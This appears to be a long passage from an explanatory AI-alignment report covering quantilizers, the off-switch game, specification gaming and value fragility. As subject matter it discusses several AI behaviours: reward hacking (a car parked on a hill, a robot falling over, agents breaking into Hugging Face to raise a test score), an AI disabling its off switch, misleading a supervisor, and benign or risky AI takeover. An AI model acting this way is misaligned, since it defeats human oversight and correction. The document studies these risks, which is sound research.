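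Vivek Hebbar, another researcher, pointed out that the AI can reach this conclusion using its own imperfect evaluations, because it can also evaluate the plan "search everything and take the top-scoring plan." Suppose the AI expects a wide search to have a 90% chance of finding a plan worth 100 and a 10% chance of finding one that only looks good and is worth −1,000. The search is worth −10 on average, so a modest plan worth 60 is better.

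### An AI that wants the wrong thing

This kind of reflection protects whatever values the AI already has, including wrong ones. Rohin Shah objected that the errors could enter during training. The trainers might reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds. Or the AI might make real diamonds but think of them as pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the universe with clear quartz. This AI isn't fooling itself, because it wants quartz. Similarly, the mother might raise a son who values challenges rather than hard work, and who signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

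Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection. When an AI's concept of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's, the AI can believe it has found an excellent way to make diamonds while the programmer thinks it has exploited a loophole. The conflict seems to disappear only if one ignores the programmer's point of view.

Turner agreed that a superintelligent AI that cared about something irrelevant instead of people would be deadly. But he denied that every difference in values leads to a search for the worst possible disagreement. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't looking for the drink on which they disagree most. He also argued that some flaws rarely matter. A value that controlled someone's behavior only when she saw a particular QR code would probably not change her life much. The flaw could matter more if other people knew about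 the code and could show it to her.

Shah also doubted that reflection would fully protect the AI's concepts. Suppose the diamond maker runs so many factories that a saving of 0.001 percent is worth a lot of effort. One idea saves energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. The AI must decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for savings keeps leading it to borderline cases where its concept may be wrong, even though it isn't trying to fool itself.

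Another participant replied that Turner was discussing how an AI should think, while Shah was also asking how people could get it to think that way. Any design might end up with unintended values, but an AI that cares only about evaluations also tries to defeat its evaluator. Shah answered that a comparison has to consider the size of the errors, because one large error in an AI's own values can be worse than two small ones. He added that an evaluator can have flaws as long as the agent it evaluates can't exploit them.

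Turner's argument therefore works best for errors that the AI would regard as errors. An AI that has misunderstood what people care about and is satisfied with its understanding has no reason to hold back. Errors in Û are of this second kind, so they are the more worrying case for ambitious value learning.

### Pushing toward a goal without maximizing

Katja Grace questioned the premise for a more basic reason in her AI Impacts essay, noting that maximizing a utility function perfectly takes more computation than any physical system can do. Everything that pursues goals in the real world, including people, is at best what she calls a pseudo-agent, which pushes toward certain outcomes without taking every opportunity to bring them about.

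Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north." The rules reliably produce a tidy house, but they don't lead the robot to improve itself or look for strange new ways to tidy. A more ambitious AI might try to make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and making strategic plans, as a good manager would. It would not invent nanotechnology to control customers' brains, because it wasn't built to behave that way.

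She guessed in 2022 that the AI systems of the time were closer to the tidying robot than to a utility maximizer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 fit this description less well, because they found strange new ways to influence a test score. They show that AI can search inventively for a high score without being a perfect maximizer, so the impossibility of perfect maximization is only limited comfort.

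Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, argued that nobody could give a real AI a fixed, exact utility function. Suppose programmers want an AI to maximize the number of paperclips. If the function scores what the AI's cameras see, the AI will have an incentive to stare at paperclips, because looking away lowers its score. If the function scores the AI's internal model of the world, the programmers must know in advance how a future superintelligence will represent a paperclip, and that representation may change as the AI learns. Millidge concluded that any capable AI with a complicated goal must learn its utility function from examples and cope with the errors in it.

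Millidge saw some advantages in this. New data could correct a learned function after deployment. The AI would probably learn the function with the same methods it uses to learn about the world, so the function might generalize about as well as the AI's other knowledge. If the planner optimized the function too hard, Millidge expected the AI to act confused rather than competently pursue an alien goal.

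The last of these hopes is doubtful. A commenter pointed out that maximizing the expected value of any utility function produces coherent choices, however bizarre the function is. A function that has come to depend only on what the sensors show, as in the museum example, still gives a capable planner a clear goal. The first hope also depends on the AI accepting correction.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer, the main earlier design that limits optimization and comes with a guarantee. It starts from a base distribution over possible actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by Û, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, weighted by their original probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

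Let γ(a) be the base probability of an action a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Picking from a fraction q of the distribution can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

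The guarantee holds however wrong Û is, because Û doesn't appear in it. Suppose an action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, and Û mistakenly ranks every catastrophic action at the top. A maximizer that considers all these actions will certainly choose a catastrophic one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose one with probability at most 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000.

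The table shows the tradeoff between benefit and risk at different values of q. It gives the chosen action's average score in standard deviations above the average action, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| q | Average score | Highest chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
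| 0.000001 | 4.95 | certain |

Each tenfold reduction in q multiplies the possible risk by ten but raises the score by less than the previous reduction did. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since taking the best of 100 samples makes any action at most 100 times more likely. In this example, the best of 100 scores about 2.51 on average, slightly less than a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on harm can have a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

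Quantilizers also avoid a problem with satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. An AI that only has to reach a certain score might build a maximizer, because a maximizer is very likely to reach it. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if people in the base distribution almost never would.

### Where the guarantee fails

The limit applies to a single decision. If a quantilizer makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent, compared with about 1 percent under the base distribution. Two separate choices with q = 0.01 can even make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times likelier than under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once keeps the limit at 100 times, but then the AI can improve each decision much less.

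Taylor gave an example of why checking each decision separately isn't enough. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and either choice is ordinary. Unknown to its designers, another computer records the choices as zeros and ones and eventually runs them as a program. A particular sequence of trades could then launch a hostile AI.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe. Being 95 percent confident from experience alone that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in a million would require observing about 3 million harmless actions. The actions must also be safe for the AI to imitate. A vague order that does no harm when given to a human assistant could be dangerous when given to a superintelligent AI.

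Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when Û also underrates some actions. Let k be a limit on how far the base distribution's true performance falls short of its score on average, and let c be the most that Û can underrate any action. Then

true performance ≥ score − k/q − (1 − q)c/q,

where the performance and score are the quantilizer's averages. If Û never underrates anything and k is 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 falls short of its score by at most 0.1. If Û can underrate actions by 1 point, the limit rises by 99 points. The base distribution may look safe on average only because some actions are much better than their scores, and the quantilizer may never pick those actions.

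MIRI mentions a related difficulty, which is that ordinary actions may tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose half of them save a life and half cause a death, through chains of events that nobody can foresee. These effects cancel out for someone who acts at random. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could in principle keep all the harmful actions and none of the beneficial ones.

Carey tested quantilizers in three games where an AI could earn the proxy reward by cheating. In one, a car was supposed to drive to a finish line but earned reward for being as far to the right as possible. An AI trained to maximize this reward stayed on the hill on the right. In another, a simulated robot was supposed to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximizer learned to fall over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball where it would keep bouncing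 and scoring points.

The quantilizers learned from people's highest-scoring demonstrations, and they beat the maximizers by the true standard in all three games. One quantilizer did substantially better than an AI that imitated all the demonstrations, but only in the leaning game. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that imitator. Carey's theory guaranteed good results only for pinball, so these experiments don't confirm the guarantee or show that quantilizers are useless where it doesn't hold. The LessWrong article *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

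### Uncertainty about the utility function

An AI might also become cautious because it doesn't know which utility function is right. Suppose it considers two candidates equally likely. A familiar plan is worth 60 under both, while a radical plan is worth 100 under the first and −200 under the second. The radical plan has an expected value of −50, so the AI chooses the familiar one. It would choose the radical plan only if it were more than about 87 percent sure of the first candidate.

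Uncertainty can also make the AI willing to let people stop it. In a simple model called the off-switch game, an AI can act, switch itself off, or let a person named Alice decide. Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting is then worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Alice always knows whether the action is good, letting her decide is worth 6 on average, because she will stop only the bad actions. Even if she makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time, letting her decide is worth 3.2.

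This willingness disappears as the AI becomes more confident. If it is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and letting a fallible Alice decide is worth 7.4, so the AI acts without asking. This is usually the better choice if the AI is right about the candidates, but if they are all wrong, it may become confident in one anyway and treat Alice's objections as mistakes. Shah thought that a realistic AI would probably disable its off switch, learn as much as it could about what people want, and then optimize for the result.

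It is possible to calculate how much protection averaging gives. Suppose one candidate is never off by more than ε for any reachable outcome, the AI gives it a probability of w, and the scores of the other candidates span a range of at most r. An AI that maximizes the average then loses at most

2ε + r(1 − w)/w

compared with the best possible outcome. The first term is the familiar 2ε limit, and the second comes from the same reasoning as the sum of U and W. If r is 100, ε is 1 and w is 0.9, the AI loses at most about 13 points. If w is 0.5, the limit is 102 points, which is no protection on a scale from 0 to 100. If no candidate is close to U, ε is large and the limit is useless whatever probabilities the AI assigns.

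An AI could instead judge each outcome by the candidate utility function that gives it the lowest value. This has the same weakness as combining reward models, since candidates learned from the same data may share an error. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem for corrections that rely on probabilities. A wide search will also find any large error in the AI's probabilities.

One participant in the discussion of Shah's essays suggested lowering each estimate by several standard deviations, with a larger reduction when the AI has more options. For millions of unrelated options, the reduction would be about five standard deviations. The participant acknowledged that the AI would then need very good estimates of extremely rare errors. Shah said he was mainly concerned that even if people knew how an AI should reason, they would not know how to make a neural network reason that way.

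### Limits on optimization in current AI

Recent work uses some of these ideas in language models. The pessimistic rule that *From Curiosity to Caution* tested on math problems penalizes answers that look unlike the model's typical ones. If r̂ is the score from a reward model and α is a measure of how unusual the answer is, the cautious score is

r̂ − λα,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is a score that never exceeds an answer's true quality and is nearly exact for good answers. If the cautious score really is never too high, the chosen answer must be at least as good as the highest cautious score. The AI would be safe however many answers it considered.

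It is hard to measure α well enough. Suppose a familiar plan scores 60 with a penalty of 5, and the waiting-list plan scores 100 with a penalty of 60. The AI correctly chooses the familiar plan, by 55 to 40. But if the waiting-list plan looks ordinary and gets a penalty of only 10, the AI chooses it, by 90 to 55. The guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the error for every option the AI might choose, and checking this is as hard as checking the accuracy of Û itself.

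Another approach limits how far ahead the AI plans for reward. An AI that writes software might first write a test, then write code to pass it. If it gets a reward only when the code passes, it may learn to write tests that are easy to pass. *MONA* (2025) studies training in which the AI optimizes each step separately and a supervisor rates how promising the step looks. A weak test then gets a low rating, and the later success of the code adds nothing to the reward for that step.

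Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the supervisor doesn't have to notice the intended trick, as long as the test doesn't look very useful. But a very powerful AI could mislead the supervisor within a single step. The report also notes that most of the methods it discusses alongside this one had not been tried in the most advanced AI systems, and that researchers still needed to find out how much the methods would reduce performance.

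Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, change both what the AI optimizes and how strongly it optimizes. Their AI would favor actions that leave people with more power to pursue a wide variety of goals, and would give less credit for gains in power that are unequal or risky. They cautiously suggest that this could be safer than pursuing a utility function directly. Their approach doesn't require knowing what people will eventually want, but it does require a sound measure of human power, because a flawed one might count options that people formally have but could never understand or use.

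All these methods need someone to decide how much optimization is too much. *MONA* points out that a penalty's strength is hard to set if supervisors can't tell when the AI is cheating. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can determine in advance when further optimization becomes harmful, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. But a limit set without knowing when harm begins could be too high, so it would have to be very cautious or rest on a guarantee like the quantilizer's.

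### The cost of staying close to the familiar

Like guided sampling, quantilizing keeps good surprises as rare as bad ones. If a person would think of a particular cure for cancer once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will produce it at most once in 10 billion. To choose it reliably, the AI would need a q of about one in a trillion, which would make the limit on harm worthless. MIRI acknowledges that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits of advanced AI as well as its risks.

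This is a serious objection for ambitious value learning if most good futures would look strange to people today, as the critic of Grace's face comparison argued. An AI that stays close to familiar plans can avoid catastrophe and may produce a good outcome, but it has little chance of getting close to the best possible one.

Because the limits lower an AI's average score, developers may also be tempted to remove them. Suppose a company reduces its AI's q from 0.01 to 0.001. In the earlier table, the average score rises by 0.7 standard deviations, and the company keeps the benefit. The risk of catastrophe could rise as much as tenfold, but most of that risk falls on other people. A company that refused to make the change might lose customers to one that did.

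Grace thinks economic incentives push both toward and away from maximizers. If maximizers often did things their owners didn't want, the owners would prefer something milder, just as many employers prefer workers who follow rules to workers who pursue the company's success in unpredictable ways. She expects the market to favor AI that achieves much of what its users want without too many side effects. She thinks such AI would probably still be more goal-directed than is best for society, since users don't bear all the harm.

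An AI might also turn itself into a maximizer. Turner imagined Nate Soares objecting that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring the overestimates back. Turner answered that an AI that cared about diamonds would not want to become "smarter" in a way that led it to deceive itself. Such caution again protects the AI's own goals rather than people's, so an AI whose concept of a diamond includes quartz would take care to make its future versions good at producing quartz.

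Grace doubts that an AI's attempts to improve itself would always make it more consistent. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it ranks oranges and pears, and decides to like them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Even if there is real pressure toward consistency, an AI can respond to it without getting closer to maximizing a sensible utility function.

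Joe Carlsmith has asked more generally whether advanced agents will optimize extremely at all. One reason to doubt it is that an AI usually has little reason to take control of everything unless its goal concerns the distant future. Grace notes that a player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game should not spend the time acquiring resources to become a better player. This reason would not apply to an AI built for ambitious value learning, because its utility function is supposed to cover the whole future.

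Nobody has shown that capable AI must become an extreme optimizer, or that it won't. Designers who avoid maximization still need some other part of the system to be reliable.

Quantilizers relax the criterion most clearly, since Û can be completely wrong about rare actions as long as the base distribution is safe and the AI doesn't make too many decisions. Planning one step at a time relaxes it somewhat, because a supervisor has to judge only the next step, though the AI can still exploit errors in that judgment. With pessimism, the criterion applies mostly to the measure of uncertainty, which must be large enough wherever Û is too high. With averaging over several utility functions, it applies to the list of candidates, at least one of which must be close to U and have a high enough probability. Turner's proposal relaxes the criterion for mistakes the AI can recognize, but for all other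 mistakes it relies on the training that gave the AI its values.

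## How close to human values is close enough, 2022 to 2026

If an AI optimizes the future for a learned utility function, that function will probably not match human values exactly. In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Grace argues that it may not have to, because people's values don't match each other exactly either.

She thinks people would probably still disagree somewhat however long they reflected, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. An AI with values inside this region would differ from a given person about as much as other people do, so for that person, a future under the AI would be no worse in expectation than a future under other people.

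Even one person may have a range of possible values. Someone who spent a century working out what they care about might reach different conclusions depending on which books they read first. A slightly misaligned AI could then have exactly the values that the person would have reached by reading the books in a different order. If so, that person has no single U, and the robustness criterion has to specify which of their possible conclusions to use when judging the outcome.

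Grace also describes a wider region of values that incentives can keep in line. Even particularly evil people seldom do anything too objectionable, because it usually isn't in their interests. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable creatures. Incentives give no protection against a sovereign AI, which would have nothing to fear from anyone.

An AI can be no worse than other people without being good. Grace acknowledges that someone could still lose a great deal if they had expected a small share of the future that the AI now takes, and if they would find a future shaped by their own values vastly better than one shaped by another person's.

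Suppose Ana would give a future run entirely by her values a score of 100, and expects to share control equally with nine other people. If she values what the others do with their shares only 5 percent as much as what she would do with them, the shared future scores 14.5. If an AI with values like theirs takes control of everything, the score falls to 5. But if she values the others' choices 80 percent as much as her own, the takeover lowers the score only from 82 to 80.

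Grace didn't find it obvious that these conditions hold, and she thought that anyone who believes they do should worry about more general problems than AI. She concluded that showing AI values to be imperfect isn't enough to predict disaster. They also have to be too far from human values, and nobody knows how far that is.

### Whether other people's values are close enough

Grace's comparison is reassuring only if a future run by other people would be good. Carlsmith questioned this in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He used the best general argument he knew for thinking that value is fragile, which relies on extremal Goodhart. If two utility functions agree only about familiar outcomes, knowing that a strange future maximizes one reveals nothing about its value under the other, which on average would be no higher than that of a random arrangement of matter.

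Nothing in this argument mentions AI. If it works for every small difference in values, it also works for the differences between people.

Carlsmith has friends who would welcome some of the futures that Yudkowsky used as examples of lost value, such as one perfect experience repeated forever. He also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians. The two groups have the same kinds of bodies and brains and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would empty it to prevent suffering.

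AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient systems for producing pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might consider the other's future a radical loss.

The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, passengers can take any line, because they all go the same way. Farther on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. A passenger who had traveled only on the shared stretch would have no reason to think the choice of line mattered.

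These examples involve people with unusually simple theories of what matters. Most people care about many things and might never want to devote the universe to just one of them. The examples therefore show that some human values diverge enormously under strong optimization, but not that two ordinary people's values would.

According to Carlsmith, nobody has yet defended the strong and convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. He points out that some disagreements come from selfishness. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, they can agree on every fact and still want different futures.

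Someone who took fragility to its extreme would trust nobody else with the future. They couldn't even trust themselves for long, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith presents this as the view the argument leads to if nothing softens it, but he doesn't attribute it to himself or Yudkowsky. He thinks many people would produce a far better universe than a paperclip maximizer.

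People live together now without sharing a utility function, partly because none of them has unlimited power. A commenter on the essay argued that if adding powerful strangers with different values were bad for us, population growth would be too, and doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. In another exchange, someone replied that Carlsmith was asking a different question. Alice's everyday choices don't usually make Bob worse off, but Bob might be horrified by what she would do with the galaxies as dictator of the universe.

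### Small differences before and after reflection

In later notes, Carlsmith separated two claims that people often treat as one. The first, which he calls value fragility, is that if two agents' values on reflection (the values they would endorse after idealized deliberation) differ slightly, then a future intensely optimized for one agent's values will usually be worth little to the other. The second, which he calls "extremely non-convergent reflection", is that people who start out slightly different will still be at least slightly different after reflecting.

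Suppose two sisters agree about nearly everything, but one cares a little more about tradition.

| | They reach the same values on reflection | They reach slightly different values |
|---|---|---|
| Value is fragile | Either sister's ideal future suits both | Each finds the other's ideal future nearly worthless |
| Value is not fragile | Either sister's ideal future suits both | Each finds the other's ideal future almost as good as her own |

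The sisters' small difference is a serious problem only if both claims are true. Carlsmith's best guess is that reflection often converges, at least for small variations on a single person. He also wouldn't be surprised if many of the futures that other people would choose after reflection were great by his standards.

This would help with AI only if the AI started with values close enough to people's to reach the same conclusions, and reflected before it acted. An AI that fills the universe with paperclips does just as much harm even if reflection would have changed its goal. A learner could also misunderstand how people want to work out their values, a mistake that a commenter raised with Shah.

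Carlsmith also doubts that fragility always requires extreme optimization. Even a mild preference for paperclips produces little that people care about, because paperclips have almost nothing to do with human values. But an AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness and honesty might behave much like one with the right ideas until it searched very widely. The closer two sets of values are, the more optimization it usually takes before they lead to different behavior.

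### Values that tolerate differences

Carlsmith lists several kinds of values that seem to avoid the problem. People who care mainly about preventing suffering, for example, would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or bare rock. Most ways of arranging matter contain no suffering, so an AI with the wrong values would probably satisfy these people by accident. It would fail them only if pursuing its goals involved suffering, for example if it ran vast numbers of unhappy minds as a means to something else.

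Other values need few resources. An AI whose goal is to have at least one paperclip can leave nearly everything to people, while an AI that maximizes paperclips leaves them nothing. A universe full of paperclips would also fully satisfy the first goal, but a single paperclip would not satisfy the second, so the harm runs in only one direction.

Even compatible goals can conflict when resources are scarce. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take what the other needs.

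An AI might also care, at least a little, about whether other people get what they value. This works especially well if those people's needs are modest. Suppose an AI controls a million star systems and values its own project in proportion to the number it keeps. If people receive n star systems, they achieve

n/(n + 10)

of the greatest value they could ever have, so 10 systems give them half of it and 90 give them 90 percent. The AI maximizes the success of its own project plus a weight, w, times the success of people's. The table shows what it gives them.

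| Weight on people's success (w) | Star systems for people | Share of greatest possible human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 22 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 306 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 2,226 | 99.6% |

An AI that cares about its own project a hundred times as much as about people still gives them 97 percent of everything they could want. Doing so takes only about 0.03 percent of the AI's star systems.

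If human value is instead proportional to resources, the AI gives people nothing at any weight in the table, just as an AI with constant returns gave everything to whichever purpose yielded more. The top row illustrates another of Carlsmith's caveats, that someone can care a little about every ant and still never do anything for ants because other concerns always take priority.

The AI also has to know what it means for people to succeed. If it gives 306 star systems to human flourishing but has the wrong idea of flourishing, it may fill them with people who feel good about friends who don't exist. Its concern for people would have the same flaw as a mistaken Û. Letting people decide what to do with the star systems would avoid this, but only if the AI had a sound concept of control, which Christiano's narrow learner also needs.

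### Many agents with different values

Many people find the fragility of value less worrying when no single agent controls the future. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but hasn't found a strong argument for it. He asks how much better it would be for several AIs to divide the universe among paperclips, staples and thumbtacks than for one AI to fill it with paperclips.

Having more agents raises the chance that one of them has the right values, but only slightly if the match has to be exact. If each AI had a one-in-a-billion chance of having exactly Ana's values, the chance that at least one of a million independent AIs had them would be about one in a thousand.

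Commenters on Carlsmith's notes suggested other benefits. If a single mind is in charge and its values are a bit off, nobody is there to correct it. Many agents who need each other's cooperation have reasons to reward helpful behavior and punish harmful behavior. They are also less likely to all overlook the same important thing.

Another commenter hoped that misaligned AIs would treat people the way society treats a completely selfish person today. The rest of the world is billions of times more powerful than he is and doesn't share his goals, but laws and moral norms let him keep some property and live as he likes. The hope depends on the AIs having similar norms or some reason to keep human ones. Such treatment would also suit someone with modest needs much better than someone whose values require whole galaxies of resources.

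Competition may favor the wrong values too. In a talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith considers a world where people have solved technical alignment but "locust-like" agents care only about growth and power. Agents who spend resources on beauty or on preventing suffering might grow more slowly and gradually lose influence. In that case, sharing power among many agents would only delay the loss of those values.

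### Takeover by an AI with good values

Closeness to human values affects what an AI would do with the world, but it may not prevent the AI from taking control. Suppose an AI scores a future run by people at 99 and a future it runs itself at 100. If it could take over with no risk and without doing anything it considered wrong, the one-point difference would give it a reason to do so.

Carlsmith argues that even a very virtuous AI might take control if it had enough ways to do so, because one of them might be legal and ethical. He notes that Yudkowsky's sovereign AI, which optimizes the galaxies and ignores attempts to stop it, sounds like a benevolent dictator. An AI might not take control if it valued fairness, legitimacy and pluralism strongly enough to prefer a world it didn't control.

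Whether a benign takeover meets the robustness criterion depends on how much weight U gives to self-government. If people care a lot about running their own affairs, an AI with exactly their values would count its own rule as a serious loss. An AI that had learned all their values except self-government would give them wonderful lives without letting them decide how to live.

When a takeover might fail, an AI's decision to attempt one depends more on how close its values are to human values. Suppose failure is worth 0 to the AI and success is worth 100. If it values a future run by people at 99, it will try only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. If value is fragile and the AI values that future at only 5, a chance above 5 percent is enough.

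People can therefore make conflict less likely by letting an AI get more of what it wants without a takeover. Carlsmith suggests credible commitments to share power, which would work best with AIs whose goals need few resources. In the star-system example, people too would set aside a small part of the future for somebody else's values.

### How one flaw could lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia*, a report from the research organization Forethought, that even if people stay in control and create a world nearly everyone would consider wonderful, that world might have only a small fraction of its potential value.

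Their benchmark is the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went as well as they do in the luckiest 0.01 percent of cases. They call a future mostly great if it has at least 50 percent of that value, and a eutopia if it has at least 90 percent. To measure value, they compare guaranteed futures with gambles between eutopia and extinction. If a gamble with a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed future, that future is worth less than 60 percent as much as eutopia.

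They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely at any one time. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. It could still contain a serious moral flaw that nobody notices:

- It might be too small. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times as valuable as one flourishing solar system, but the inhabitants of the solar system wouldn't feel that anything was missing.
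- It might have the wrong population. If total wellbeing is what matters, the best future may contain vast numbers of moderately happy beings. If only wellbeing above some high level counts, the same future could be worse than nothing.
- It might mistreat digital minds by letting people own them. Or it might give them votes and soon let them outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values matter most.
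- It might misunderstand wellbeing and fill the universe with blissful "happiness machines" that have no friends and never learn anything. If only conscious experience matters, on the other hand, refusing to build them could be the mistake.

Theories of wellbeing have different implications for the happiness machines but similar ones for today's problems. Money, education and health usually make people happier, help them get what they want, and improve their lives in other ways. A value learner that observes people today would therefore find little evidence about which theory to follow in a future where the theories lead to opposite results.

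Moorhouse and MacAskill see history as a warning because many societies practiced slavery and subjugated women, and even the victims often didn't see this as wrong. Today, the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. The present world is also deeply flawed according to many other moral views, from environmentalism to religious conservatism, though for different reasons.

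They suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors. Suppose there are ten, each between 0 and 1, and a future scores 1 on nine of them and 0.1 on the last. Its average score is 0.91, but its value is 0.1. A future that scores 0.9 on all ten is worth about 0.35, so several small flaws can also keep a future from being mostly great.

This picture helps show how one flaw could ruin a future, but the result depends heavily on the number of factors. A future that scores 0.9 on each of about 440 factors would have roughly 10⁻²⁰ of the best possible value. A critic noted that figures like this would make improving good futures seem astronomically more important than avoiding extinction, even if hardly anyone could improve them. The *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) presents these two goals as alternative ways to make the future go better. The critic also objected that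 a product of positive numbers can never be negative, while a future with enough suffering could be worse than no future.

### Value with and without a limit

The size of the loss also depends on how value grows with resources. If value is proportional to resources, wasting half of them loses half the value. If value has an upper limit, a small part of the resources may be enough to get close to it.

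The table uses the million star systems again. In the last column, value has the same limit as in the earlier example, and suffering has the same kind of limit.

| Future | Value proportional to resources | Value with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| People use 10 systems well and leave the rest empty | 0.001% | 50% |
| People use 1,000 systems well and leave the rest empty | 0.1% | 99% |
| People use every system, but get a tenth of the possible value from each | 10% | 99.99% |
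| People use 999,000 systems well, and 1,000 contain only suffering | 99.8% | 1% |

The first three futures are at least mostly great if value has a limit, but all three fall far short if value is proportional, including the one in which people have settled every star. On that second view, an AI that stopped at 1,000 systems because it valued empty space slightly too much would lose 99.9 percent of the value.

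The last row shows why a limit doesn't always make eutopia easy to reach. The good fills 999 times as many star systems as the bad, but both are close to their maximum, so they nearly cancel. If the limit applied to the good minus the bad, instead of to each separately, the future would still have nearly all its possible value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude more generally that it is surprisingly hard to specify a plausible moral view on which many different futures are nearly as good as the best. They think this is true whether or not value has a limit.

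If value is proportional to resources, a 1 percent chance of a million flourishing star systems, with extinction otherwise, is ten times as good as a guaranteed 1,000. Many people would still choose the guaranteed 1,000. If they are right, value must grow more slowly than resources, and a modest future is closer in value to a vast one than proportionality implies.

### Near misses and complete misses

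All of this assumes that AI developers can get somewhere near human values. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods won't come close. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction and left them with a taste for ice cream and sucralose. Nobody could have predicted these tastes from the selection process, and they think the preferences of a powerful AI will be just as hard to predict.

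Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most powerful AIs would not choose a future full of happy, free people, just as most alien species, if they could have whatever they liked, would not want the number of stones in every home to be a large prime.

Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the book doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility thesis, because current technology is too poor to produce an AI that misses human values so narrowly. Yudkowsky expects an AI whose values partly fit the training cases but reach their maximum somewhere completely different, rather than one that values love, fun and consciousness but not music. His disagreement with Grace is therefore mainly about how far from human values training will leave an AI. Even if quite a wide range of values were acceptable, he would expect an AI's values to fall outside it.

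The economist Robin Hanson replied to the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He argued that its reasoning also applies to human descendants, because culture and natural selection will change what they want. By that reasoning, if nobody can predict the results, people should expect their distant descendants to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker. Hanson doubts that joy is so rare, that training reveals nothing about later preferences, or that all influence over the future has to happen early.

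One commenter answered with an analogy to car engines. An engineer can change an engine's design without breaking it, but random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. Similarly, beings who enjoy life can deliberately create others who enjoy it. The analogy explains why some changes are safe, but it doesn't show whether training an AI is more like careful engineering or random change. Carlsmith makes the related point that AIs differ psychologically from people much more than people differ from one another, so fragility might be a serious problem for AI and a mild one between humans.

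### Values that only have to rule things out

Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that intense optimization for slightly wrong long-term values would leave people with almost nothing. But he argues that developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, rather than one that optimizes the long-term future. He thinks an AI could do both even if its values were somewhat alien.

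He imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Even if schmonesty permitted misleading statements about prime numbers, the second AI might still refuse every lie that would help it take over the world.

Carlsmith thinks this is more like recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph than like creating the most catlike image possible, which has the same problem as Soares's most face-like image. An AI that uses honesty only to reject options doesn't search for the most honest action, so a small flaw in its concept of honesty may never matter. People have argued that value is fragile, but Carlsmith hasn't seen a similar argument that slightly wrong standards for refusing power would usually lead to disaster.

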